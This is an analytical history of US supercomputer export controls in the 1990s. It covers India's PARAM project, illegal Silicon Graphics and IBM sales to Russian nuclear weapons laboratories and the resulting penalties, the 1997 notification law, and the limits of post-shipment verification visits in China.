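| 1990 | Cray has built No. 1205; Bush approves several sales | |
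| 1991 | Officials argue over safeguards for No. 1205 | C-DAC delivers the first PARAM |
| December 1992 | India withdraws from the purchase | |
| March 1993 | No. 1205 is still in the factory | PARAM has 14 buyers |

Business Standard's *Supercomputer Unveiled* gives the early dates for PARAM. India started the project several years before it lost No. 1205, and C-DAC delivered the first machine while the application was still pending. So the quarrel over the Institute's Cray cannot have caused the project, though it probably helped to sell PARAM.

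The earlier quarrel is a more likely cause. Gandhi asked for the project in the same period as the talks over the weather Cray and the disappointment over the model. Auerbach also wrote that India had paid for the project because it was tired of licensing battles in Washington. India set aside $10 million, which was coincidentally the price of the Cray. Dasgupta went further, writing that engineers at C-DAC and the space agency would not have made the effort without the sanctions. He knew the motives at first hand because he was one of the people who had to find an alternative, but engineers who succeed under an embargo have some reason to emphasize its role.

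India might well have built a parallel computer without any of this. Cheap microprocessors were making such machines attractive everywhere, and Business Standard mentions a similar project in Europe, where countries could buy Crays with little difficulty. The Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, the National Aerospace Laboratories, a defence research group and other Indian institutions built their own designs at around the same time. India Environment Portal's *High tech competition* describes them as rivals in the market. With that many teams at work, India was unlikely to stay out of the field because one university had a Cray.

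Martin and Raghuram attribute the atomic centre's and the defence group's machines directly to the American ban on using Crays for space and nuclear research. No reasonable change in the safeguards would have altered that, because a weapons laboratory needed its own machine however strict the safeguard plan was. Lighter conditions could have kept the Institute of Science as a Cray customer, but the atomic centre would still have built a computer unless the conditions were so light that its scientists could use the Institute's.

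Strict conditions probably protected PARAM's home market. The best evidence comes from V. P. Bhatkar, C-DAC's executive director. When Washington relaxed its controls and Cray returned to India in 1996, he questioned whether opening the market was wise and told Martin and Raghuram that the Americans did not want a supercomputer industry to develop in India. He evidently thought that free competition from Cray threatened C-DAC more than the controls had.

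PARAM was hardly a threat abroad. The 14 PARAM buyers Auerbach reported included universities in Canada, Britain and Germany and two Russian institutes. By October 1996 C-DAC had sold 30 machines, only four of them abroad, so its foreign sales seem to have stopped almost as soon as they started. By Milhollin's count, Cray had sold about 240 supercomputers in the United States and allied or developed countries by 1990.

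PARAM also did not displace American machines at the weather centre, which was familiar with both. NCMRWF bought another Cray in 2001 and more in 2006 and 2017, with IBM systems in between, even though delivery was still causing trouble. Lok Sabha's *Super Computer Deal* (2000) records members of parliament asking in April 2000 whether the government would act over the late supply of the agency's next supercomputer.

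Milhollin's argument depends on PARAM having been much less useful for weapons than No. 1205 would have been. PARAM was harder to program and probably slower than its peak speed suggested, which supports him. But India could use it in the nuclear programme without a monitor. By the American estimate it ran at about 2,000 MTOPS, which in the Energy Department's 1998 view was fast enough to be useful to India's weapons designers. The refusal should therefore be judged by comparing a supervised Cray with an unsupervised PARAM, and that comparison depends on whether anyone could have supervised a Cray at a university. Milhollin thought nobody could. If he was right, refusing the sale at least denied India the better machine for a few years. But the refusal gained little if Cray's representatives could have supervised it, since India had PARAM in either case.

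According to the Wisconsin Project's *Made in America*, the Institute of Science did obtain American computers after the years of delay, and IBM upgraded one of them without a licence, in apparent violation of the law. The Customs Service opened an investigation. In May 1998, days after India's nuclear tests, Tech Monitor reported that an Indian research centre had an IBM machine rated at more than 11,000 MTOPS, several times the American estimate for PARAM. Commerce had approved the sale partly because the centre was not on its published list of buyers of concern.

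## Russia: weapons laboratories that bought without a licence

Between September 1996 and early 1997, Russia's two main nuclear weapons laboratories obtained American computers without the licences that US law required. Critics blamed the looser rules of January 1996, and Congress tightened them before the end of 1997. Neither laboratory had agreed to a safeguard plan, so the cases show how the seller's own checks and the exemption that let exporters send civilian buyers machines of 2,000 to 7,000 MTOPS worked in practice, not how well supervision worked.

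### Licensed sales for reactors and weather

Moscow had also bought powerful American computers legally. In August 1990, after a nine-month wait, Control Data received a Commerce Department licence to send six mainframes, worth $32 million, to the Soviet Union. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. OKs Mainframe Sale to Soviets* (1990), they were the most powerful computers the West had ever sent there, and Soviet engineers were to use them to analyse the safety of civilian power reactors. Tech Monitor identified the machines as Cyber 960s and said their purpose was to prevent another Chernobyl.

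The Export-Import Bank, a US government lender, later backed the sale with $21 million in credits. By then Control Data had shipped the machines, and Tech Monitor reported that they were being used for reactor safety. That account seems to have come from the company, and no inspector appears to have published anything about how the machines were used.

After the Soviet Union broke up, the Russian weather service, Rosgidromet, bought two computers from Cray. Its spokesman told reporters it had received the signed contract and hoped for an Export-Import Bank loan, according to The Moscow Times' *Weather With a Cray*.

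No safeguard terms for either sale appear to be public. The Cybers were general-purpose mainframes and may have been too slow to count as supercomputers. Whether the Crays needed safeguards would have depended on their speed and on whether Rosgidromet bought them before or after January 1996, when a reform let civilian buyers have much faster machines without a licence. Both sales had a narrow civilian purpose, like the one to the weather centre in New Delhi, but there is no comparable evidence that Americans supervised the machines.

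### The applications that Washington sent back

The weapons laboratories wanted Western machines because Russian industry could not supply equivalents. Goodman and colleagues wrote that in the early 1990s Russian factories could not reliably mass-produce chips with more than about 30,000 transistors, while Western firms were putting over a million on a microprocessor. Soviet designers had tried to compensate by linking many slow processors, and programmers by finding better algorithms.

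The Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Says "No" to Supercomputers for Russia's Nuclear Weapon Labs* reports that Convex, a subsidiary of Hewlett-Packard, applied in November 1995 to sell three computers to the laboratories, and that IBM later applied to sell them one.

| Computer | Speed in MTOPS | Price | Destination | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex SPP 1200 | 4,564 | $3.8 million | Chelyabinsk-70, later changed to an institute in Moscow | Commerce returned the application |
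| Convex, first smaller machine | 1,630 | $1.5 million | Arzamas-16 | Convex withdrew the application |
| Convex, second smaller machine | 1,870 | $2.6 million | Arzamas-16 | Convex withdrew the application |
| IBM SP2 | 780 | Not reported | Arzamas-16 | Commerce returned the application |

The IBM machine was the slowest of the four, but the laboratory could have raised its speed to 7,000 MTOPS or more by adding processors. The stated purpose of all four machines was civilian work on pollution modelling and nuclear safety.

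In the summer of 1996 Viktor Mikhailov, Russia's atomic energy minister, asked the US government about a much larger machine, the Convex SPP 2000. When the US energy secretary asked what he wanted it for, he replied in September that it would "confirm the reliability" of the Russian arsenal, which means checking that a warhead would still explode with its intended force. He said the other computers were for civilian work. The United States and Russia were both about to give up nuclear testing under the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, and American laboratories were also turning to simulation to maintain old warheads.

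His candour about the large machine made the smaller ones harder to approve. The Defense, Energy and State Departments and the arms control agency voted against the remaining Convex sale, and Defense and Energy also opposed IBM's. Commerce took no position on either. After a White House meeting in mid-October, Commerce "returned without action" both applications, saying it had too little information about the end use. Harold Johnson of the GAO told a House subcommittee in April 1997 that this was neither an approval nor a denial, though it blocked the sales. In December the State Department told the Russian ministry that the applications were inconsistent with US export control policy.

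A Convex spokesman told the Wisconsin Project that the company was ready to adopt a security plan against misuse. Johnson wondered how the United States could devise a plan that would detect weapons work at a nuclear weapons laboratory. His doubt was reasonable, since the laboratory's staff would have known far more about disguising a warhead calculation than Convex's engineers knew about recognising one. But Johnson added that officials had a better chance of devising a plan if the exporter at least applied for a licence.

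### A minister announces his purchases

On 13 January 1997 Mikhailov told a press conference that his ministry had obtained American supercomputers after all. He listed four from Silicon Graphics and one from IBM. According to Diamond (1997), in *U.S. Investigating Computer Exports To Russian Nuclear Weapons Labs*, the announcement was deliberate and shocked officials in Washington.

Mikhailov had a political reason to publicise the purchases. He said American negotiators had promised Russia fast computers during the test ban talks, so that it could check its warheads without exploding them, and had then broken their word. The State Department denied that anyone had made such a promise. Announcing the purchases let him show that the refusal in October had not stopped him.

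Gary Milhollin of the Wisconsin Project told Congress that without this boast, Americans would probably never have heard of the sales. The 1996 rules required exporters to keep a record of every computer they sold above 2,000 MTOPS. They did not have to report sales they judged exempt to the government, so if they misjudged a customer, the evidence stayed in their own files.

### Silicon Graphics and Chelyabinsk-70

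Silicon Graphics, the Californian workstation maker, acquired Cray Research in 1996. That September it shipped four Challenge L systems, worth $650,000, to Chelyabinsk-70, a mostly closed laboratory that claimed to have developed most of Russia's warheads. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Russia's Nuclear Labs Get U.S. Supercomputers*, the order went through Catalyst Silicon Solutions, a Canadian firm that distributed Silicon Graphics machines in Moscow.

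The company confirmed that the buyer was not on the Denied Parties List, the government's list of people and organisations barred from American exports, and obtained a statement of end use. In a press release, Silicon Graphics (1997) summarised the laboratory's stated uses as modelling water pollution from radioactive substances, modelling the atmosphere and studying the safety of nuclear power plants. The company concluded that it was selling to a civilian buyer and needed no licence.

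These checks were far too weak. Silicon Graphics knew the buyer's official name, the All-Russian Scientific Research Institute for Technical Physics, and in May 1995 the Commerce Department had published a directory of Russian defence sites that listed the institute's product line as "development of nuclear weapons" and its civilian products as "N\A". Johnston noted that the institute's own website also described its work on nuclear explosives. Silicon Graphics should have questioned even the end-use statement, since two of its three purposes involved radioactivity or reactors.

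Edward McCracken, the chief executive, at first said the company believed it had complied with the law, though he admitted that staff had not asked the right questions or referred the sale to senior management. He later said "we were naïve here in Silicon Valley". A Commerce spokesperson replied that the law required exporters to know their customers, and that the company should have called if it was unsure. Hewlett-Packard's export manager said his firm would have filed a licence application for that type of buyer, and its subsidiary Convex had filed one for the same laboratory.

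Milhollin (1997), in *Selling US Supercomputers*, did not believe the mistake was innocent. He pointed out that Silicon Graphics had Russian sales staff in Moscow who must have known about a laboratory that had designed warheads for 40 years. He also blamed Commerce. He said the administration's nuclear experts had asked it early in 1996 to send computer makers a list of sensitive sites in Russia and China, and it had refused because it did not want to name sites in friendly countries. If that is right, Commerce made a serious error, but its refusal does little to excuse a seller that could have found this site in Commerce's own directory.

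The speed of the machines is less certain than the identity of the buyer. Two had eight processors and two had four. Milhollin wrote that the laboratory could expand each to 4,400 MTOPS by adding processors, while Diamond gave 4,400 as the speed of all four together. Milhollin's version fits better with another of his figures. He put a 16-processor machine from the same Power Challenge range, which the company had sold to China, at about 6,000 MTOPS. If the Russian machines used the same processors, the CTP formula gives the following speeds:

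| Processors | Estimated speed in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1,600 |
| 8 | 3,100 |
| 12 | 4,500 |
| 24 (all four machines linked) | 8,900 |

The last figure is close to Johnson's estimate of 9,000 MTOPS for a cluster of the laboratory's new machines, which makes the others more credible. On these figures, only the two eight-processor machines exceeded the limit of 2,000 MTOPS for military and weapons-related buyers when they left the factory. The two smaller machines would still have needed a licence if the company knew they were for nuclear weapons work, because that rule applied at any speed.

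The case took six years to settle. In January 2003 Silicon Graphics pleaded guilty to two felony charges and paid $1 million in criminal fines and $182,000 in civil penalties. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the civil settlement also covered illegal computer exports to Israel and missing reports on exports to China, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The Bureau banned the company from exporting to Russia for three years but suspended the ban on condition that it committed no further violations there. During those years the company also needed written consent to repair or maintain any computer for a Russian military or nuclear user. By 2003 the laboratory's machines were more than six years old. A safeguard plan would have given officials similar control over repairs from the first day, when the laboratory most needed them.

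### IBM and Arzamas-16

IBM's Washington office said in early 1997 that it knew nothing about a sale to Arzamas-16. Mikhailov had described the purchase as a single RS/6000 SP system of 10,000 MTOPS. Diamond reported that the price was $7 million and that the sale involved a European middleman.

That October The New York Times reported a different number, saying the laboratory had received 16 RS/6000 computers that IBM had built in Germany. According to the Jamestown Foundation's summary of the story, *Expose About Russian Purchase of Advanced U.S. Computers*, they went by air to Amsterdam and then overland to Russia, supposedly for a Russian software company.

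The two descriptions may refer to the same equipment, because an SP system consists of linked RS/6000 computers. James Rubin, the State Department's spokesman, said he believed these were the computers for which the Russians had unsuccessfully sought a licence. Sixteen machines of the refused model, at 780 MTOPS each, would rate about 9,600 MTOPS under the CTP formula if fast links connected them. That is close to Mikhailov's figure of 10,000, though the match could be a coincidence.

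An IBM spokesman said that the company had tried to recall the machines and had cut its ties with an overseas reseller that refused to cooperate. *Controversy Over Russia Supercomputer Purchase* (Disarmament Diplomacy, 1997) reports his remarks and Rubin's. The Russian ministry insisted that it had bought the equipment through normal channels and broken no American rules.

On 31 July 1998 IBM's Russian subsidiary, IBM East Europe/Asia, pleaded guilty to 17 counts. It admitted that in late 1996 and early 1997 it had sold and exported computers to Arzamas-16 while "having reason to believe" that the laboratory would use them, directly or indirectly, in work on nuclear explosives. The quotation is from a Justice Department release reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *IBM Computer Exports Violation* (1998). A judge imposed the maximum criminal fine of $8.5 million, and Commerce added a civil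 penalty of $171,000 and a suspended two-year ban on the subsidiary's exports. During those two years the subsidiary had to seek permission for any deal with a nuclear or military buyer and could not use the exemption for fast computers, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *IBM East Europe/Asia Ltd. Fined $8.5 Million for Illegal Exports* (1998).

IBM was in a worse position than Silicon Graphics in one respect, because it had applied for a licence to sell to this laboratory. Someone in the company therefore knew that the laboratory was a sensitive buyer and that Washington had not approved the sale. It is unclear whether staff at the Russian subsidiary knew this at the time, but "reason to believe" was enough for the charges.

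Both criminal fines work out at $500,000 per charge, so the difference between them reflects the number of charges. The penalties look modest compared with the reported prices. Silicon Graphics paid $1.18 million in total over a $650,000 order, and IBM paid $8.67 million over one of about $7 million. Companies also had to consider legal costs and bad publicity, but neither firm lost the right to export. Milhollin had wanted Silicon Graphics to lose it for six months to a year.

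### Unlicensed sale or diversion

Silicon Graphics said in a February 1997 statement that it was investigating whether someone had "diverted" the computers to an inappropriate use. The word favoured the company because it implied that the seller had acted properly and the buyer had then cheated.

"Unlicensed sale" is a more exact term than "diversion" here. The computers went to the laboratory that had ordered them, and the export would have been illegal even if the laboratory had run only groundwater models. There may also have been a diversion, since the laboratory promised to study pollution and Mikhailov then told the press that the machines would be used for the nuclear arsenal. But the guilty plea did not depend on any diversion, and nobody outside Russia appears to have published evidence of what the computers calculated.

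The IBM shipment was also an unlicensed sale, since IBM's subsidiary admitted that it had exported the machines to Arzamas-16 with reason to believe they would help weapons work. It looks more like a diversion because the cover story was that the machines were for a software company. If the subsidiary had believed that story, a buyer or middleman would have diverted the machines from a civilian firm to a weapons laboratory.

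Rubin explained that the government had not approved the 1996 applications because officials feared that a laboratory would receive a computer for groundwater research and then use it on warheads. A safeguard plan addresses that risk, but the United States chose not to test one at these sites. In October 1997, however, Rubin suggested that Russia might keep IBM's machines if it could show that their use was non-military. Outsiders would then have had to establish what a weapons laboratory had done with machines that had run for months without outside supervision.

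Ivan Sofronov of Arzamas-16 helped write the 1992 proposal for jointly supervised Western supercomputers in Russia. Four years later his laboratory got American computers with no supervision. The laboratories may have preferred this, but it is hard to be sure, because Convex's offer of a security plan never got far enough for them to have to accept or refuse guards and inspections.

### How much the laboratories gained

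Milhollin told Congress that the Silicon Graphics machines would help Russia design warheads faster and more cheaply, and make its missiles more accurate. He said each machine was at least four times as powerful as anything the Russians had owned before.

Johnson's figures suggest a smaller gain. He thought it unlikely that Russian military and nuclear laboratories had previously had anything faster than about 3,500 MTOPS, because neither the United States nor Japan was known to have sold them such a machine, and no other country made one. One of Chelyabinsk-70's eight-processor machines was no faster than that, and a cluster of all four would have been about two and a half times as fast. Johnson's total of 14,000 MTOPS included the ministry's other purchases, but the IBM equipment was at a different laboratory.

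The laboratories' previous best was at most 3,500 MTOPS, and Johnson said it might have been considerably lower. Milhollin's factor of four, applied to a machine expanded to 4,400 MTOPS, implies a previous best of about 1,100. Russian officials also claimed a tenfold improvement. Milhollin applied this claim to the Silicon Graphics machines, but Diamond applied it to the 10,000-MTOPS IBM system, which would make the previous best about 1,000, close to the estimate from Milhollin's factor of four.

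The Energy Department gave the same House hearing a lower estimate. According to Milhollin, it assumed that the laboratory could have linked its designers' desktop Pentium computers into one parallel machine. He called this unrealistic and said that other experts in the department had estimated gains of 30 to 100 times. He also accused the department of a conflict of interest, because Silicon Graphics supplied much of the computing power for the department's programme to maintain warheads without tests.

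The conflict of interest is a good reason to treat the estimate with caution, but the department's method had some merit. Milhollin compared the new machines with those the laboratory was already using. Judging what export controls could have prevented also requires knowing what the laboratory could have built without the purchase. In 1992 Goodman and colleagues had already described free software that let a group of workstations share one calculation. But like India's PARAM, linked Pentiums would probably have been slower in practice than their rating.

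William Reinsch, who ran export controls at Commerce, went further, testifying in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Proliferation and U.S. Export Controls* (1997) that building a nuclear weapon "does not require sophisticated computers" and that the computing power needed to develop one was already widely available abroad. His first point is sound but has little bearing on Russia, which had built thousands of weapons and wanted to keep them reliable without testing. His second fits poorly with Johnson's evidence that only American and Japanese firms made computers above 3,500 MTOPS. Reinsch was also defending a policy his own department had promoted.

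The Energy Department's 1998 view that Russia would mainly gain confidence in its existing stockpile is the most plausible. Mikhailov had asked for help with exactly that. He also told the press that Russia was still designing new warheads and expected to buy American machines capable of 100 billion operations per second in 1997. That was more than 20 times the speed of a fully expanded Silicon Graphics machine, so he evidently did not think the 1996 purchases had met his laboratories' needs.

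### The law of November 1997

Floyd Spence, the Republican who chaired the House National Security Committee, and Ronald Dellums, its senior Democrat, proposed that exporters should no longer judge buyers for themselves. The computer industry objected, and President Clinton's national security adviser threatened a veto. The White House backed down, and on 18 November 1997 Clinton signed the measure as part of the annual defence authorization act.

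Sections 1211 to 1215 of the act set out the new rules, which Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604* reproduces with later amendments. Under section 1211, anyone who wanted to export a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country had to notify Commerce first, even if the buyer was civilian. Commerce had 24 hours to pass the notice to the Defense, Energy and State Departments and the arms control agency. The exporter needed a licence only if one of the five agencies objected in writing within ten days.

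Congress also made the limit harder to raise. The President had to send Congress a report on foreign suppliers, possible military uses and the effect on national security, then wait 180 days, which Congress later cut to 60. He could remove a country from the Tier 3 list after a report and a 120-day wait, but he could not remove a nuclear-weapon state outside NATO, such as Russia or China.

Section 1212 required a list of every computer above 2,000 MTOPS exported since 25 January 1996, with its speed, maker and buyer. Section 1213 required Commerce to visit each newly exported one in a Tier 3 country after delivery and to explain to Congress any visit it did not make. Section 1214 ordered a GAO study of sales between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS. It also required Commerce to set up a procedure for exporters to ask about buyers they had doubts about.

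The notice requirement would probably have stopped the two larger Silicon Graphics machines, because the Energy Department would have recognised the institute's name and was already opposing similar sales. The smaller two, at an estimated 1,600 MTOPS each, were below the limit. A seller that believed the buyer was civilian could still have shipped them without notice and sold the extra processors later.

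IBM's shipment would have been harder to catch. If each of the 16 computers ran at about 780 MTOPS, none needed a notice unless the exporter declared them as one system. Even a notice would have named the Russian software company, and officials would have had ten days to find out who was behind it. A visit after delivery could have exposed the cover story, since an inspector would have found no computers at the software company. But section 1213 required visits only for computers exported from the United States, and IBM had built these in Germany.

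## China: visits after delivery and what they could verify

The 1997 law required the Commerce Department to visit every newly exported computer above 2,000 MTOPS in a Tier 3 country. Almost half of those computers went to China in the first year, but officials visited only one of them. Chinese rules prevented nearly all the other visits. Even where governments cooperated, officials could confirm a computer's location without learning what it had calculated.

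### A Cray for the Chinese weather service

The United States effectively denied China high-performance computers until 1993, according to the Wisconsin Project (2017). The policy came under pressure when Cray Research asked to sell a $2 million machine to the State Meteorological Administration, China's national weather service. The Los Angeles Times' *China Computer Sale Causes Split* (1992) reported that the State and Commerce Departments supported the sale while the Pentagon was trying to block it. Pentagon officials argued that China could also use the computer for research on nuclear weapons, missiles and anti-submarine warfare. The machine could perform 958 million calculations per second, and Senator Jesse Helms complained that the United States and its allies had never sold China anything above 70 million.

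President Bush approved the export five days before he left office in January 1993, over objections from the Defense Department, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the intelligence agencies and the arms control agency. Time's *A Chinese Puzzle for Clinton* identified the machine as a Cray M92 and gave its speed as 650 million calculations per second. This differs from the other reported figure, perhaps because the two reports used different units. Both figures were far above the 195 MTOPS limit then in force.

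The sale seems to have stalled after that. In November 1993 the Clinton administration allowed the export of an $8 million supercomputer, which had been held up by a dispute over Chinese missile sales to Pakistan (Whitaker 1993, *US lifts ban on sale of computer*). *Current Risks*, a student web page at Stanford University, describes that machine as a Cray for weather analysis. It may have been the same order, but the price was four times as high, so the weather service could have switched to a larger model or ordered a second computer.

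No safeguard terms appear to be public for either sale. A Cray spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that the computer would be "a highly secured system", usable only for weather. He must have meant that guards and procedures would restrict its use, since the hardware could run other programs. By the end of 1992, the regulations already contained a safeguard plan meant for buyers like China, so officials probably imposed at least part of it.

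Between February 1998 and March 1999, Commerce approved nine licences for computer sales to China that exporters had first hoped to make without a licence. GAO reported that all nine required the buyer to comply with a safeguard plan and the exporter to verify delivery and installation. The buyer also needed Commerce's permission before passing the computer on. GAO did not report which safeguards each plan contained.

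Better-known conditions applied in Hong Kong, which had returned to Chinese rule in 1997. When the Hong Kong Observatory, the city's weather office, bought a Cray SV1, the United States insisted on round-the-clock closed-circuit cameras and limited access to a handful of officers with security clearance. Chan Chik-cheung, a senior forecaster, told Tech Monitor that he could see the computer through a glass wall but could not touch it. He understood the American worry, saying that a machine able to model the atmosphere could model a nuclear bomb. The cameras recorded who went in, but someone would still have had to read the computer's own records to find out what those people ran.

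### Sales after the 1996 reform

Licensed machines soon became a small minority. After January 1996 an American firm could sell a computer of up to 7,000 MTOPS to a Chinese civilian buyer without applying for an export license. In April 1997 William Reinsch of the Commerce Department told the House of Representatives that 46 American supercomputers were in China. At a Senate Governmental Affairs Committee hearing that June, Senator Thad Cochran suggested that the 46 might be "only the tip of the iceberg".

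Sales of these computers to China without a licence rose quickly. The House Select Committee's *High Performance Computers* (1999), a chapter of the Cox Report, counted 23 in 1996 and 123 in 1997. GAO had counted 77 from January 1996 to the end of September 1997. If both counts are right, American firms shipped 69 computers in the last three months of 1997, almost as many as in the previous 21 months. Exporters may have hurried because Congress was about to require advance notice of such sales. But demand was also growing, and in the first nine months of 1998 exporters gave notice of 434 more sales.

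The Select Committee added these figures to 23 licensed sales and concluded that China might have received 603 American high-performance computers since 1996. That total is almost certainly too high, because the 434 were planned sales. Commerce's list for Congress recorded only 191 computers exported to China between November 1997 and November 1998. Replacing the 434 with 191 gives a total of at most 360.

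About 77 percent of these computers ran below 4,000 MTOPS, and the Select Committee found only two licences for machines above 10,000. It estimated that a complete three-dimensional simulation of a warhead would need a million MTOPS or more. Slower computers could help with two-dimensional models, which are less accurate, but the committee acknowledged that their precise value for this was unclear.

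In the best-known sale of the period, Silicon Graphics shipped a 16-processor Power Challenge XL to the Chinese Academy of Sciences in the spring of 1996. The machine ran at about 6,000 MTOPS and was paid for with a World Bank loan. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Chinese Missile Site Gets U.S. Supercomputer*, Silicon Graphics had no export licence, and its head of corporate marketing said the company was "very comfortable" with the sale.

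At 6,000 MTOPS, the machine was below the limit for civilian buyers but three times the limit for military ones, so the legality of the sale depended on whether the Academy was a civilian or a military buyer. Its institutes had helped to develop the flight computer for China's DF-5 intercontinental missile and membranes for enriching uranium. But the Academy also ran much of the country's civilian science, which made it harder to classify than the Russian laboratory Chelyabinsk-70, whose main product was warheads. The company's 2003 settlement with the US government apparently did not cover any illegal sale to China.

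A visit would not have resolved the doubt, because an inspector would have found the computer where Silicon Graphics had sent it, in the Academy's new network centre. The Academy advertised the machine as available to "all the major scientific and technological institutes across China". To judge how they used it, the inspector would have needed to know which institutes had logged in and what they had run.

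In December 1996 a Hong Kong reseller sold a Sun Microsystems computer to a laboratory of the same Academy, but before delivery the order passed to a "Changsha Science and Technology Institute", which received the machine in March 1997. The reseller said it had understood that the institute was educational. Frank Deliberti, an enforcement official at Commerce, asked the US embassy in Beijing about it.

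The Chinese trade ministry at first denied any military connection. It then told the embassy that the real buyer was the Yuanwang Corporation, reportedly part of the government's defence technology commission. It also said that the end-use statements were fictitious and that the Changsha institute did not exist. Sun got its computer back in November 1997. The Arms Control Association's *Congress Considers Tightening Export Controls for Supercomputers* describes the recipient as a weapons laboratory of the Academy, which does not match the Select Committee's more detailed account.

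A visit could have exposed this case, because the computer was not at the laboratory named in the original order. Officials instead uncovered it by asking questions through the embassy.

### What a visitor checked

For a post-shipment verification, the Bureau of Export Administration could send a team from the United States, usually two agents who spent two or three weeks in a country or group of countries. These teams also checked prospective buyers and explained the export rules to local businesses. In fiscal 1998 they went to Russia twice and to Israel, Egypt and India once each, but not to China. Otherwise, an officer of the Foreign Commercial Service made the visit from the nearest US embassy or consulate. These officers' main job was promoting American exports, so they were checking on customers they would normally have been trying to please.

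Commerce's guidelines, as GAO summarised them, told the visitors to find out:

- the computer's serial number and, if possible, whether anyone had upgraded it
- its location, including the new address and a contact if the buyer had resold it
- whether its use was consistent with the stated purpose
- who had remote access, and why
- whether the site's security suited the stated use or seemed too strict for a commercial building
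- whether there were signs of military ownership or of work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons

The visitors then reported the result as favourable or unfavourable. A favourable result meant they had seen the computer and found nothing inconsistent with the licence, or with the rule that had allowed the sale without one. After an unfavourable result, Commerce's enforcement office could open an investigation, depending on how serious the inconsistency was.

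The serial number was good evidence of which computer was on site, because a visitor could compare it with the exporter's records, and an owner would have had to forge a label or move the computer to defeat the check. The evidence of how the computer was used was much weaker because it came mainly from the owner's answers and the building's appearance. A guarded door might suggest secret work, but civilian sites such as banks also had guarded doors.

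Officials from the Energy Department's weapons laboratories told GAO in 1998 that it was easy to hide how a computer was being used, and that the visitors could not tell, partly because they had received no training in computers. GAO thought experts could find out by analysing the computer's internal data, though this would be costly and intrusive. A large computer usually stays in place after a visit, but its users can switch programs within minutes.

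For the few computers under a full safeguard plan, inspectors could have asked for the usage logs. Commerce officials told GAO that they might have reviewed logs in the past but no longer did. They had not made any short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring. They said that monitoring the plans was ultimately the exporter's responsibility.

### One computer in 191

GAO's September 1999 report contains two easily confused sets of figures, one for planned sales that exporters reported to Commerce and one for computers that had left the United States.

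| | China | Other countries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Planned sales, February 1998 to March 1999** | | | |
| Notices that Commerce received | 503 | 435 | 938 |
| Allowed without a licence | 442 | 386 | 828 |
| Licence required after an agency objected | 59 | 42 | 101 |
| **Exports, November 1997 to November 1998** | | | |
| Computers exported | 191 | 199 | 390 |
| Visits completed | 1 | 103 | 104 |
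| Visits not completed | 190 | 96 | 286 |

The other nine notices were incomplete. Of the 101 sales that needed a licence, Commerce approved 16, denied six and returned 79 applications without action, which in effect blocked those sales. Many objections about China concerned telecommunications companies, which the arms control agency believed had close ties to the military.

Officials had completed 0.5 percent of the required visits in China within the first year or so. Outside China, they had completed about half and had planned or requested most of the rest. GAO reported that 190 visits in China had not been completed because 105 computers had arrived before China agreed to any visits, 82 had arrived later without a document that China required, and three requests were pending. GAO described the first two groups, 187 computers in total, as almost two-thirds of all unverified exports.

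Commerce reported to Congress that all 104 completed visits were favourable, partly because it counted a suspicious check as unfinished. That check had found that a distributor had sold two computers to a military user in apparent violation of US rules. GAO did not name the country, though its breakdown of unfinished checks indicates that it was not China. With that check included, officials had results for 106 computers and suspected that two of them had gone to an unauthorised user.

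The suspected rate of about 2 percent is weak evidence about the 190 unvisited machines in China. Governments that admitted inspectors may have had less to hide, and inspectors would have passed any computer that was in the right place, regardless of what its owner ran on it.

### The arrangement of June 1998

American officials had sought visits in China since the early 1980s, but Beijing had refused on grounds of national sovereignty. The House Select Committee pointed out that, despite the refusal, the United States had kept approving computer exports to China and had increased them in recent years.

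In June 1998 Commerce reached a memorandum of understanding with China's Ministry of Foreign Trade and Economic Cooperation. It was not legally binding, and it applied only to computers shipped from 26 June. The Select Committee listed five limits in the way China interpreted it:

- An American request for a visit did not oblige China to agree.
- A Chinese ministry would carry out the check.
- US embassy and consulate staff could attend only if China invited them.
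- China would decide when a visit took place, and whether it took place at all.
- No visit could happen more than six months after the computer reached China.

The committee called the terms "wholly inadequate". It could not publish the full text because the Clinton administration said China would object. Iain Baird, a senior Commerce official, described the arrangement more favourably, saying that the ministry carried out the checks with the US commercial attaché present. This may have been true of the visits that took place, but by 12 November 1998 there had been only one, with another pending.

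The demand that a Chinese ministry carry out the check was less unusual than the committee's account implies. According to GAO, Britain, Germany and France also did not let American officials inspect computers. They did the checks themselves and sent Washington the results. But Washington trusted those governments more than it trusted China's. A British inspector had little reason to cover up for a British company that misused an American computer, while the Chinese government might itself be the hidden user.

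The six-month limit was a more serious weakness. A buyer who intended to move a computer to a military site could leave it at the declared address for half a year and then move it without risk of a visit. The limit also ruled out a second inspection later, when the owner might have found a new use for the computer or resold it.

China would allow a visit only if its government had issued an end-user certificate for the computer, a document naming the buyer and the intended use. American rules did not at first require exporters to get one for sales without a licence, so the 82 computers shipped after June 1998 fell outside the arrangement. Commerce closed this gap in January 1999 by requiring a certificate for every computer above 2,000 MTOPS shipped to China after 11 February. The Select Committee doubted that this would help much because the Chinese office that handled certificates and arranged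 visits reportedly had a staff of five. At the previous year's level of sales, each of them would have had to arrange about 38 visits a year.

### Whether the visits were worth making

GAO described the visits as important for detecting and deterring physical diversion, in which a buyer resells the computer or moves it to another site. A buyer who did this could lose the chance to purchase another computer if an inspector found the first one missing. But GAO added that the visits, "as traditionally conducted, do not verify computer end use", and US officials agreed that this reduced their value.

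Both points are correct, and the known cases illustrate each problem. The Sun computer and the two machines resold by the distributor went to the wrong owners, which a visit could reveal. The Academy's Power Challenge stayed in place and served institutes all over the country. A visit that confirmed a machine's location would not have deterred a weapons designer with an account on a university computer.

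Commerce told GAO that the visits took enforcement staff away from investigations, and that inspecting every machine would soon be impossible as computers became faster and cheaper. It also thought it futile to ask to see computers that had reached China before the arrangement or without certificates. GAO replied that Commerce could not name any other check it had missed for lack of staff, and had no analysis showing when inspecting every machine would become impossible. GAO's criticism of the evidence was fair, but the trend Commerce described was real. By 1999 Commerce was raising its thresholds because it expected ordinary servers to exceed the old ones.

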